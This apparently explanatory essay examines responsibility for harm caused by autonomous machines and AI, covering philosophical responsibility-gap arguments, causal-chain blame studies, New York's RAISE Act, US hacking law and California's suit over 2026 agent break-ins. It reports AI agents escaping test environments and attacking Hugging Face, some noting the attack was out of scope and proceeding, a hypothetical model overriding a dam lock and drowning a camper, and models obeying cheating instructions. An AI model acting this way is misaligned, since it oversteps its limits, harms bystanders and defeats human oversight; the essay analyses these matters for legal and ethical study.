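| Candidate | Reason to blame them | Sparrow's objection |
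|---|---|---|
| The programmers | They built the aircraft | They may have warned the army of its limits, and they could not predict what it would learn |
| The commanding officer | She sent it into battle knowing that it might go wrong | She did not choose the target, and the more freely the aircraft chooses, the less fair it is to blame her |
| The aircraft | It chose the target | It cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it |

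Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions to weaken their commander's control but are too young to be blamed. He argues that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

The officer is the hardest candidate to rule out. Sparrow agrees that an officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, because she accepted that risk when she gave the order. He thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets. But an officer who sends out an aircraft knowing it might massacre prisoners has also accepted a risk. It is fair to blame her if she took that risk without good reason, though not to treat her as if she had ordered the massacre.

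John Danaher is more interested in what people will want after a machine has hurt someone. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), argues as follows:

1. When someone causes harm, people look for a person who deserves punishment.
2. Robots will cause more and more harm.
3. So people will look for someone to punish, either the robots or those who made them.
4. Often neither will deserve it, because robots lack the necessary mental capacities and their makers neither intended the harm nor were reckless about it.
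5. People will then want a punishment that nobody deserves, which Danaher calls a retribution gap.

Danaher distinguishes this from a gap in compensation, which insurance could fill, and does not treat it as an argument against robots. The danger is that people will find a scapegoat. They may even blame the machine itself, as Basil Fawlty does in the comedy *Fawlty Towers* when he thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. In one experiment that Danaher cites, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it was more autonomous. He worries that manufacturers could make robots seem more human so that customers would blame the robots instead of the company.

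The fourth step is the most doubtful. Danaher counts gross negligence as a ground for punishment, but not ordinary negligence. He also denies that releasing a highly autonomous machine is always reckless, since people don't say this about other useful products that sometimes do harm. This argument is reasonable for a robot waiter that might spill soup on someone, but much less convincing for a system that its makers think might kill millions.

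### How large is the gap?

*Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) asks when a responsibility gap could occur. Königs imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate the dangers, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted what it would do, but she is plainly to blame. She would be even more clearly to blame if she had known of a high risk or had wanted to hurt people. So a gap can occur only when everyone has taken proper care, and Königs says that people who believe in the gap have not specified which of those cases they mean.

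This challenge connects the gap with the dispute over negligence. If Zimmerman and Rosen are right, the careless engineer may not be to blame. But as Königs observes, the machine's autonomy would not be the reason, because she would be just as blameless if she had carelessly built a bridge.

One could meet the challenge by pointing to a careful developer whose system does something that would be a crime if a human did it, such as bombing prisoners. Such a case seems possible, and the survivors would have a grievance that the victims of a collapsed bridge might not. But cases like this make up only a small part of the harm that autonomous machines do.

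Königs also doubts that responsibility gaps would do much damage. Some critics fear that developers will stop taking care if nobody can fairly blame them, but he replies that careless developers can always be fairly blamed, so they still have an incentive to take care. He adds that an army can spare civilians and avoid excessive force whether or not anyone is responsible for what its weapons do. He also responds to the worry that killing without responsibility shows disrespect for the enemy. He thinks the best way to show respect for civilians is to avoid killing them, which might even require autonomous weapons.

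Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, take the worry about incentives more seriously. They point out that a car's behaviour may depend on its driver, its manufacturer, several software companies, data from other drivers and a licensing agency. Each of these people and organisations may have a legitimate excuse for a crash, and the more often they can use such excuses, the less reason they have to prevent the next one.

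Königs is right that carelessness remains blameworthy, but penalties can deter it only if other people can detect it. Suppose that skipping a precaution saves a company 30 and causes an accident, and that the penalty for carelessness is 100. If investigators can prove carelessness 80% of the time, the company expects to lose 80, so it takes the precaution. If nobody can understand its software and that figure falls to 20%, the company expects to lose only 20, so it gains by skipping the precaution. Its managers would be equally to blame for skipping it in either case. A shortage of evidence can therefore encourage carelessness, as critics fear, even if there is no true responsibility gap.

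Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that blame is only one of four kinds of responsibility that AI can weaken. A doctor who relies on an opaque program may be unable to explain her diagnosis to a patient, and a government that relies on one may be unable to explain its decisions to the public. The fourth kind, active responsibility, is the duty to prevent harm. An engineer who thinks only about what the technology can do may neglect this duty without causing an accident.

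The proposed remedy is "meaningful human control". Systems should respond to the relevant reasons of the people they affect, and at least one person involved in designing or using a system should understand both what it can do and her own responsibility for it. Under this arrangement, a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour is to blame for that decision, and can't use the unpredictability as an excuse.

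Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* by arguing that responsibility is flexible enough to include machines. People already respond to a dangerous machine by correcting it, restricting it or taking it out of use. These are sensible ways to prevent more harm, but they don't satisfy someone who wants an apology or wants to see a wrongdoer punished. Tigard's view answers Danaher only if people can learn to want something other than apology or punishment.

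Recent papers disagree about whether AI agents can create a gap in responsibility. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns that an AI agent could commit a crime for which nobody is responsible, because its users and developers do not fully control it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers the hardest case to be an agent whose human owner nobody can identify. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) says there is no such gap. It argues that such systems cannot bear any responsibility and so cannot take any away from people, which leaves all of it with the designers, deployers and operators.

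The break-ins of 2026 are a poor example of a responsibility gap. The Claude models behaved in ways Anthropic did not expect, but they reached the internet because of a configuration error, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards for its tests. Whether anyone was negligent depends on what a reasonable tester would have checked and how much was at stake. The models' autonomy doesn't settle the question, since the tests were meant to find out what they could do.

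### Blameless risks

Even a real responsibility gap would not make anyone safer. If a Mars vehicle falls into a hole, NASA loses it whether or not a technician was at fault.

Suppose two projects each have a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing a million people. The leaders of the first have done every test worth doing, and nobody would be to blame if it went wrong. The leaders of the second have skipped a cheap test that would have removed the danger. The expected loss is 200 lives in both cases, and someone living near either project would have the same reason to worry.

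The second project may be easier to make safe. Critics can shame its leaders, and a regulator can order them to do the test. Such pressure cannot make the first project safer, because its leaders are already doing everything anyone could reasonably ask of them. Someone would have to invent a better safeguard or persuade them to give the project up.

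## How many steps can separate a person from a harm before blame runs out?

No fixed number of steps frees a person from blame. Blame depends partly on whether the person could have foreseen and prevented the harm with reasonable effort, so someone five steps away from a death can share the blame for it while someone one step away may be blameless. But distance usually makes a harm harder to foresee, and people tend to judge distant contributors more leniently.

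Suppose a researcher publishes a method for training AI models to persist when they meet obstacles. A company uses it to build a model, and a water utility connects the model to the gates of its dam. One evening an operator tells the model to lower the reservoir before six the next morning. The day shift has locked the gates in the control software because people are camping downstream. The model bypasses the lock and opens the gates, and a camper drowns.

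| | What they chose | What they could foresee | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | To publish the method | That some model, somewhere, would push past a limit | Publish tests for this along with the method |
| Company | To train and sell the model | That it would sometimes get round controls | Test it against locked controls and warn buyers |
| Utility | To let software control both the gates and the lock | A drowning, since its staff knew about the campers | Fit a mechanical lock |
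| Operator | To set the task and the deadline | A drowning, if she had read the day shift's note | Read the note |
| Model | To get round the lock | Whatever it could infer from the lock and the note | Stop and report the lock |

The utility is probably more to blame than the operator, although she is closer to the death. It knew that people camped there and had months to fit a mechanical lock, while the operator missed one note on one evening. The researcher is the hardest to judge, because her blame depends on how one describes the harm. She could foresee that a model would override a safety control, but not that a gate would open on a camper at this dam. Courts have the same difficulty. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (Cheung, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that judges disagree about how specific foresight has to be, and that a defendant may be guilty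 if she should have foreseen the general type of harm.

### When another person's choice intervenes

Now suppose that the operator opens the gates herself, because she has read the note and wants one of the campers dead. Most people would blame her and lose interest in the researcher. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended this reaction in *Causation in the Law* (1959), arguing that a free, informed and deliberate act by a second person who means to cause the harm usually breaks the causal chain between the first person's act and the harm. Cheung and colleagues illustrate the idea with a man who throws a lit cigarette into a shrub. If somebody else pours petrol on the flames, people tend to call that person the cause of the damage, but if the wind fans the flames, they trace the damage back to the cigarette.

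Most of the exceptions follow from the words "free" and "informed". *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg 2023) quotes a summary by the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams. The second person breaks the chain only if he is old enough to be responsible, of sound mind, fully aware of what he is doing, and not under pressure from the first person's conduct. So the chain survives if the person pouring the petrol is a small child, thinks it is water, or is acting because the smoker is threatening him with a gun.

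Hart and Honoré recognised another exception for people who have a duty to guard against the act that follows. A house-sitter who leaves the front door open can't excuse herself by saying that the burglar acted freely. The rule also doesn't protect people who order or hire others to do harm. Cheung and colleagues write that in American and British criminal law, a person who hires a killer is generally at least as culpable as the killer.

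Michael Zimmerman's argument about ignorance would excuse many people, but in *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* (1985) he argued that a second person's free act need not reduce the first person's moral responsibility at all. If two people each knowingly help to kill someone, it is hard to see why one's guilt should make the other's smaller. The opposite view implies that it would, because it treats blame as a fixed amount to be divided among the people involved.

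Blomberg supports the same conclusion with two cases. A gangster, Stringer, wants a man called Mouzone dead. In the first case, Stringer shoots at Mouzone, with an 80% chance of killing him. In the second, he truthfully tells a violent robber, Omar, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Stringer knows there is an 80% chance that Omar will kill Mouzone because of this, and Omar freely decides to do so. Stringer's aim, the odds and the result are the same in both cases, so Blomberg holds that Stringer is equally to blame for the killing in each.

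Blomberg knows of no legal system in which Stringer would be liable for telling Omar the truth. If Stringer had lied about the murder, an American court could convict him of instigating the killing, and a German court could convict both him and Omar as perpetrators.

Some philosophers reply that Stringer has less control when he works through Omar because Omar, unlike a bullet, might change his mind, for example if he sees a police car outside Mouzone's house. Blomberg answers that this fragility matters only because it usually makes the result harder to foresee. Someone who murdered people with a very complicated contraption would still be a murderer. In this example, the 80% already accounts for the chance that Omar will turn back.

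This answer is convincing when a person wants the death, but most people in the dam chain do not want anyone to die. Blomberg thinks that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's wrongdoing can also be responsible for it, though not fully to blame. He also accepts that the legal rule may be good policy, since a court cannot easily find out what Stringer foresaw.

### Can a machine's act break the chain?

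A person's act does not break the causal chain if it rests on a mistaken belief, and the same should apply to a model. When Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in 2026, it assumed it had permission and barely examined that assumption. A human tester who did the same would not have been acting with full knowledge. OpenAI's agents come closer to Hart and Honoré's description of an act that breaks the chain, because some of them wrote that their attack was out of scope and went ahead.

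It is harder to say whether such an agent acts freely, because its developer shaped its tendencies. Blomberg discusses a similar case, a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele. A supremely intelligent being called Diana assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom, having worked out that the person who grows from it will do a particular thing thirty years later, after thinking rationally about what is best. If that act is a murder, Blomberg argues, Diana is responsible for it, however well the murderer reasons. An AI developer also makes an agent but can't predict everything the agent will do, so the developer's blame depends on how much it could foresee. The model's ability to deliberate does not reduce that blame.

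There is also a practical reason not to let a model's act break the chain. In Williams's account, a person who intervenes replaces the first person as the responsible party. A model cannot replace its developer in this way, because it has no money to pay compensation and cannot serve a sentence, so breaking the chain would leave a responsibility gap. The gap does not prove that the developer is to blame, since sometimes nobody is, but it removes much of the reason for letting an intervening act break the chain.

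It makes more sense to treat the model's act like the wind. Hart and Honoré thought that natural events break a chain of causation only when they are extraordinary coincidences, as when a man knocks someone down and a falling tree then kills the victim where he lies. A model that gets round a lock after a company has trained it to persist is much more like the wind than the falling tree. A developer could reasonably plead coincidence for a freakish failure, but not for another surprise of a kind its models have already produced several times.

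### One chain and a thousand chains

Suppose that each of the five steps in the dam example has a probability of one half, given that the earlier steps have happened. The chance that all five happen is:

(1/2)^5 = 1/32, or about 3%

That figure applies before anyone knows whether the researcher will publish. Once she has published, four steps remain, and the chance of a death is 1/16, or about 6%. It rises to 12.5% once the company has built its model, 25% once the utility connects the model to the gates, and 50% once the operator sets the task. The operator's act is therefore eight times as dangerous as the researcher's, which is a good reason to expect more care from the operator.

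But across 1,000 such chains, the expected number of deaths is 1,000 × 1/32, or about 31. If the chains are independent, the chance that nobody dies is less than one in a trillion. Any researcher who publishes can truthfully say that her own paper will probably kill no one. A journal or government that sets the rules for all 1,000 can't say this about them as a group, because the steps between a paper and a death reduce the risk from each paper, but the remaining risks add up.

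Halving the probability of any step in the chain halves the expected deaths. If mechanical locks cut the chance of the last step from 1 in 2 to 1 in 20, expected deaths fall from 31 to about 3. The best place for a safeguard is the step where it is cheapest and works best, which may not be the step taken by the person most to blame.

Suppose instead that all 1,000 chains share a first step, one researcher's decision to publish a method. The expected number of deaths is still 31, but there is an even chance that she doesn't publish and nobody dies. If she does publish, the expected number is about 62. Her decision is four steps from each of those deaths, but it affects the expected number far more than any operator's decision does. The developer of a model that thousands of other companies build into their products is in a similar position.

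The philosopher Derek Parfit warned against ignoring small chances in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined engineers who ignore any one-in-a-million risk, even though each of many components in a nuclear reactor has that chance of failing catastrophically on any given day. If 100 reactors each had 100 such components, there would be 10,000 such risks a day, and a catastrophe would happen about every 100 days on average.

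Publishing the 1,000 methods may still be justified if together they save far more than 31 lives. But the researcher can't treat her own contribution to the risk as zero just because it is small and far away.

### How people judge a chain

In most experiments on causal chains, people blame whoever acts last and whoever means harm. In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) asked people to rate events in sequences that ended badly. Participants rated intentional acts higher for both cause and blame than unintentional acts or physical events, and later events higher than earlier ones. They also blamed people more for outcomes that were easy to foresee.

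Denis Hilton, John McClure and Robbie Sutton (2010) found an exception to the preference for later events. People tended to pick the most recent event as the cause when a chain consisted only of physical events, but they traced the cause back to an earlier event if it was a human action. This fits Hart and Honoré's example of the cigarette and the wind.

People may be lenient towards distant contributors because they think those contributors could foresee less. *A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment* (Engelmann and Waldmann) reports three experiments, with 1,302 participants in all, that varied the number and strength of the links between an act and its outcome. Longer chains and weaker links both led to more lenient judgments, and foreseeability was the crucial factor in both cases. The effect of distance was small, however, once the researchers had controlled for factors that earlier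 studies had mixed up with it. Engelmann's doctoral thesis, *The role of causal representations in moral judgment* (2022), offers the explanation that a chain can make the connection between act and harm seem weaker, so people assume the agent was less able to foresee the harm. For a single act, the arithmetic of the five half-chances supports that assumption.

Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron reported in 2002 that people also consider harm that is only a by-product more moral than harm done directly. Ziano, Wang and colleagues repeated one of Royzman and Baron's studies with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online, and found the same preference in both groups (*Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*).

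In most of these studies the people in the chain acted independently. Cheung and colleagues wanted to know what happens when one person instructs another. They gave 90 people in Britain a story in which Adam tells Ben to attack a woman named Veronica, and she dies of her injuries. Participants divided responsibility between the two men, and on average gave Ben the larger share:

| | Adam, who gave the instructions | Ben, who carried them out |
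|---|---|---|
| Cause | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| Blame | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| Punishment | 45.6% | 54.4% |

In a second study, with 256 people, some participants read a version in which Veronica survives the attack with a damaged leg but later dies when the injury makes her fall downstairs. Others read similar stories about different crimes. The extra step made people rate both attackers as less of a cause and less deserving of punishment, but the differences were small, and blame ratings did not differ significantly.

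A third study, with 136 people, varied what each man wanted. When Adam had asked Ben only to "rough up" Veronica, people judged Adam more leniently than Ben. When Adam had wanted her dead, their judgments of the two men did not differ significantly. Across their experiments, Cheung and colleagues found that intent had a larger effect than distance.

These results also count against the idea that people think of blame as a fixed amount to be divided. Among participants who read that Adam had not wanted Veronica to die, 72.7% gave Ben the maximum blame and 45.5% gave it to Adam. Those figures add up to 118.2%, so at least 18% gave the maximum to both.

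People are likely to blame a developer less when its model kills somebody, both because the developer acted early in the chain and because it did not want the death. Only the leniency about distance is closely related to foresight, and that leniency is not justified if the developer knew the risk. None of these experiments put an AI model at the end of the chain, so they can't show whether people would blame the model, the user or the company that built it.

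### Giving the task to a machine

Distance can also change how people behave. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), by Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, reports 13 studies of this with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves.

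Other participants had a machine report for them. When they had to write explicit rules for it, about three-quarters were still honest. When they chose examples for it to learn from, about half were. When they only had to set it a goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, more than 84% cheated. They could get the money without telling the machine to lie or deciding exactly how it would lie.

Köbis and colleagues also compared how people and language models responded to written instructions to cheat. The models carried out most requests to be completely dishonest, while people carried out fewer than half, even though they would have earned more by obeying. General reminders about ethics did little to change the models' behaviour, but a specific ban on cheating in the task worked better. The models are old by late-2026 standards, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

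A second person in a chain may prevent harm by refusing to go along. If a compliant machine replaces him, the chain is just as long but more likely to end in harm. The person who sets the machine's goal can't use distance from the harm as an excuse. Someone who turns a dial towards profit, knowing that the machine can profit only by lying, has chosen lying as the means.

These were small lies for small sums, and nobody got hurt. Presumably far fewer people would set a vague goal if they thought someone might drown as a result. But the operator at the dam did something similar when she gave the model a deadline and let it choose the method.

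### Many hands

A harm can also have many contributors side by side. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson objected to blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what that person could actually control, and to blaming the whole organisation, because that treats those who objected like those who went along. He preferred to ask whether each official's act or omission contributed to the result, and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion. An official who could not foresee a colleague's particular mistake can still be to blame if she should have known that the organisation was likely to produce mistakes of that kind.

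Parfit considered an extreme case in which each person's contribution to a harm is too small to notice. At first, each of a thousand torturers has his own victim and turns a switch a thousand times. Each turn increases the victim's pain imperceptibly, but together the turns cause agony. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that every torturer still acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together cause harm.

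He also criticised the habit of dividing a result by the number of people who produced it. Suppose 100 campers drown at the dam, and any one of the four people in the chain could have prevented all the deaths. Each then had as much reason to take care as if she had been acting alone, although dividing the deaths equally would make her responsible for only 25.

In practice, people often blame the nearest operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers, even though the operator had limited control over what happened.

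One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at this kind of flying. Public accounts focused on the pilots. Elish uses case studies, so she shows that blame can fall this way but doesn't measure how often it does.

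The fatal Uber crash of 2018 followed the pattern. Engineers had switched off the car's emergency braking before the crash. A safety driver was supposed to watch the road, but investigators found that she had been watching a television programme on her phone. In 2019 prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

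The driver was at fault, but a company can foresee that a person's attention will wander when it relies on her alone to stay alert for hours beside a machine that usually works. Blaming only her would not change the task or the car for the next driver.

### The clause that New York removed

New York's legislature briefly wrote its own answer to the problem of intervening agents. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original text of the RAISE Act, covered "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of damage. If an "intervening human actor" inflicted the harm, it would not count as a result of the developer's activities unless three conditions held:

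- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm;
- the other person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities;
- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

The law firm Baker McKenzie described the clause as a legal defence. It was stricter on developers than a simple version of Hart and Honoré's rule, because a terrorist's free and deliberate act would not automatically have excused the company whose model helped him. The defence also applied only when a human inflicted the harm, so it would not have protected the developer if a model drowned 100 campers after an operator innocently asked it to lower a reservoir.

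The word "probable" was the weak point. Suppose a million people use a model, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it for an attack. Any particular user is very unlikely to attack, but the expected number of attackers is ten, and it is almost certain that somebody will attack. The clause did not specify which probability counted. If a model created a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone would kill a million people, the attack would not be probable on either reading. The developer could have used the defence even if it had known the risk and could easily have prevented the attack.

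Governor Kathy Hochul signed this text on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with legislators to change it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original article with one that omits the clause. Under the new definition of catastrophic risk, it is enough that a model would "materially contribute" to the harm.

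New York's amendment removed the defence along with a ban on deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban was a main reason for having the defence, so removing both does not show that New York decided to hold developers responsible for what other people do with their models. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Developers now risk these fines for failing to publish safety documents, report incidents or follow their own safety plans, and for making false statements.

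The governor's stated objection to the original was also about something else. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment addressed her complaint by bringing the Act closer to California's law, which Gluck points out had neither the ban nor the clause.

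Neither version of the Act lets victims sue under it, but both leave victims' rights under other laws unchanged. The new text preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. A company whose model contributes to a disaster can therefore still argue in court that someone else's choice broke the chain of causation between the model and the disaster.

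## How does the law treat harm by machines that nobody intended?

American law often holds people responsible for harm they did not intend. The federal hacking law can cover unintended damage, but only if the break-in itself was intentional. This makes it hard to prosecute the companies whose AI models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. Civil suits usually require less proof about anyone's state of mind, and strict liability requires none.

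### The Morris worm

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, to show how weak network security was. He wanted it to spread widely without slowing anything down, so he made it check whether each computer already had a copy. But a programmer could have blocked the worm by making a computer falsely report that it had one, so Morris programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that report.

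Morris underestimated how often the worm would check a computer for an existing copy of itself. After he released it on November 2, it copied itself so many times that computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed. He and a friend sent anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time. Dealing with the worm cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000.

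*United States v. Morris* (1991) concerned a statute that punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby damages information or prevents others from using it, causing a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that he had not intended to stop anybody from using a computer. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this did not matter because "intentionally" applied only to the access.

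The judges relied mainly on the statute's history. The 1984 version put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and put it only before the access. A House committee had called the new offence a "malicious damage" felony, which gave Morris some support. But the judges thought that Congress had required intent mainly to protect people who access someone else's files by accident, which Morris had not done. They upheld his conviction. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

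### What the hacking statute requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act still treats the break-in and the damage separately. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an analysis by lawyers at Ballard Spahr, covers the provisions most relevant to AI agents. GovInfo publishes the official text, and the Legal Information Institute's *18 USC 1030* has an older version with much the same three levels of damage offence.

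| Offence | State of mind about the act | State of mind about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Taking information | Intentional access | None required |
| Computer fraud | Knowing access, with intent to defraud | Covered by the intent to defraud |
| Sending harmful code | Knowing transmission | Intentional damage |
| Reckless damage | Intentional access | Recklessness |
| Other damage | Intentional access | None required |

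The last offence is close to the one Morris committed. "Damage" here means impairing data or a system, so an agent causes damage if it deletes a customer's account but not if it only reads files.

The last two offences do not require anyone to want the damage. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but someone must still have entered the computer intentionally.

### Were the companies reckless?

Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could plausibly say that OpenAI disregarded a known risk. OpenAI told highly capable models to hack, deliberately switched off safeguards, and left the test environment connected to the outside through one piece of third-party software. On July 9 the models found a flaw in that software. Two days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems, where they carried out about 17,000 actions.

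Cohen and colleagues support this theory with the Morris case and with *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, a 2021 case in which a remote software update unintentionally damaged a car and the court found that the owner had adequately alleged intent. Both precedents are weaker than they look, because Morris meant his worm to enter strangers' computers and Porsche meant its update to enter its customers' cars, and only the damage was unplanned. OpenAI meant its models to attack the targets in the test, not Hugging Face, so in its case the entry was unplanned too. The judges in Morris's case quoted a Senate report, according to which Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. OpenAI could therefore cite the Morris decision in its defence.

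A prosecutor might argue that the agents themselves intended to get in, since some of them wrote that the attack was out of scope and went ahead anyway. Under American law, a company can be guilty of a crime because of what an employee intended while doing the company's work, and the prosecutor could argue that the same rule should cover its AI agents. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, doubts that this would succeed. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, an Associated Press report (Tucker, 2026), he points out that the companies never told the agents to enter another network, and predicts that an agent's intent will be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". An employee, unlike an AI agent, is a person whom a court can question and punish separately. Cohen and colleagues say that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when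 an AI system causes the intrusion.

Michael Zweiback, who once led the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, is more confident. He told Tucker that the department has statutes it could use against a company that was reckless in testing its agents. He is probably right about the damage, but prosecutors would also have to show that the access was intentional, and even extreme carelessness about whether a model gets out is not the same as intending it to. Evidence that OpenAI had expected the escape would help more but might not be enough, because in 1986 Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" for this kind of access to make the test stricter.

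Anthropic and Meta say that a misconfiguration left their test environments connected to the internet. If nobody at either company knew about the open connection, they look negligent rather than reckless. OpenAI chose to remove its safeguards, which makes it easier to prove that it was aware of the risk. Any company that has another such incident will find it harder to say it was unaware of the risk.

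Hugging Face or another victim could sue under the same Act. Cohen and colleagues suggest arguing recklessness or foreseeability, but the victim would still have to show a violation, and so would again face the problem of proving intentional access. The Act also rules out civil claims under it for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, and a developer would surely argue that this covers a claim about a badly trained model.

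FBI Director Kash Patel has described a narrower target than the statute allows. Senator Josh Hawley asked him about the break-ins at a hearing in September 2026. Tucker reports that Patel replied that the bureau should use its resources to pursue people who act "with the intention to commit a criminal act" when they create models that go rogue. He added that people should not be punished for lawfully creating something that a criminal later changed and distributed.

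Neither of Patel's examples resembles the 2026 incidents, in which no developer wanted a crime and no criminal altered a model. His test would also exclude the offence of reckless damage, even when the defendant broke in on purpose. But he was describing priorities, not the law, and prosecutors can choose others. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, the department must prioritise cases in which someone uses AI to get into a computer illegally. The order does not change what prosecutors must prove about the defendant's state of mind.

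### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* avoids the problem of intentional access because it does not rely on the hacking statute. It uses two state laws:

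- the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices;
- the law of public nuisance, which lets officials act against something that endangers the community.

California courts have held that a business can violate the state's Unfair Competition Law without intending any injury. Public nuisance doesn't require a wish to hurt anyone either, but it can require that the defendant knew of the hazard. In 2017, a California appeals court held three manufacturers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous, even though they were trying to sell paint and not to poison children.

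Bonta mainly argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had got out and were misusing other people's resources. Ignoring such signs would be reckless and missing them negligent, but under these laws Bonta may not need to prove which it was. He also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

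According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. How strongly this shows that the harm was foreseeable depends on the dates. Eighty incidents before July would have been ample warning, but incidents discovered later are better evidence of the danger than of what OpenAI should have expected when it began the test. Bonta complains that the company has refused to give him the details.

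California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from risky practices. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that it is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total depends on how a court counts violations. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, which is very little for OpenAI, so a court order to change how it tests models would matter much more.

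OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". He said OpenAI has published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions. He said the company would keep working with Bonta's office.

The reply may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it is an awkward defence, because a problem that every laboratory has identified is foreseeable. OpenAI could still argue that it was as careful as its competitors. American courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tugs had them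 at the time. Hand wrote that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a new safety device.

Current AI practice may be open to the same criticism. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

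### Why the AI law did not apply

California's SB 53, which came into force on January 1, 2026, gives the largest developers 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident". But as KQED explains, the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the Hugging Face attack did neither. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The legislature set the threshold by the amount of harm, not by intent, so the state had no right to an early report of an accident that might have warned it about a worse one.

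State officials have turned to older, more general laws instead. On August 4 a group of attorneys general, including the Iowa Attorney General (2026), wrote to OpenAI about the attack. City & State PA (2026) quotes them as saying the company may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. Later that month Alabama demanded documents, citing a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, has also been making inquiries.

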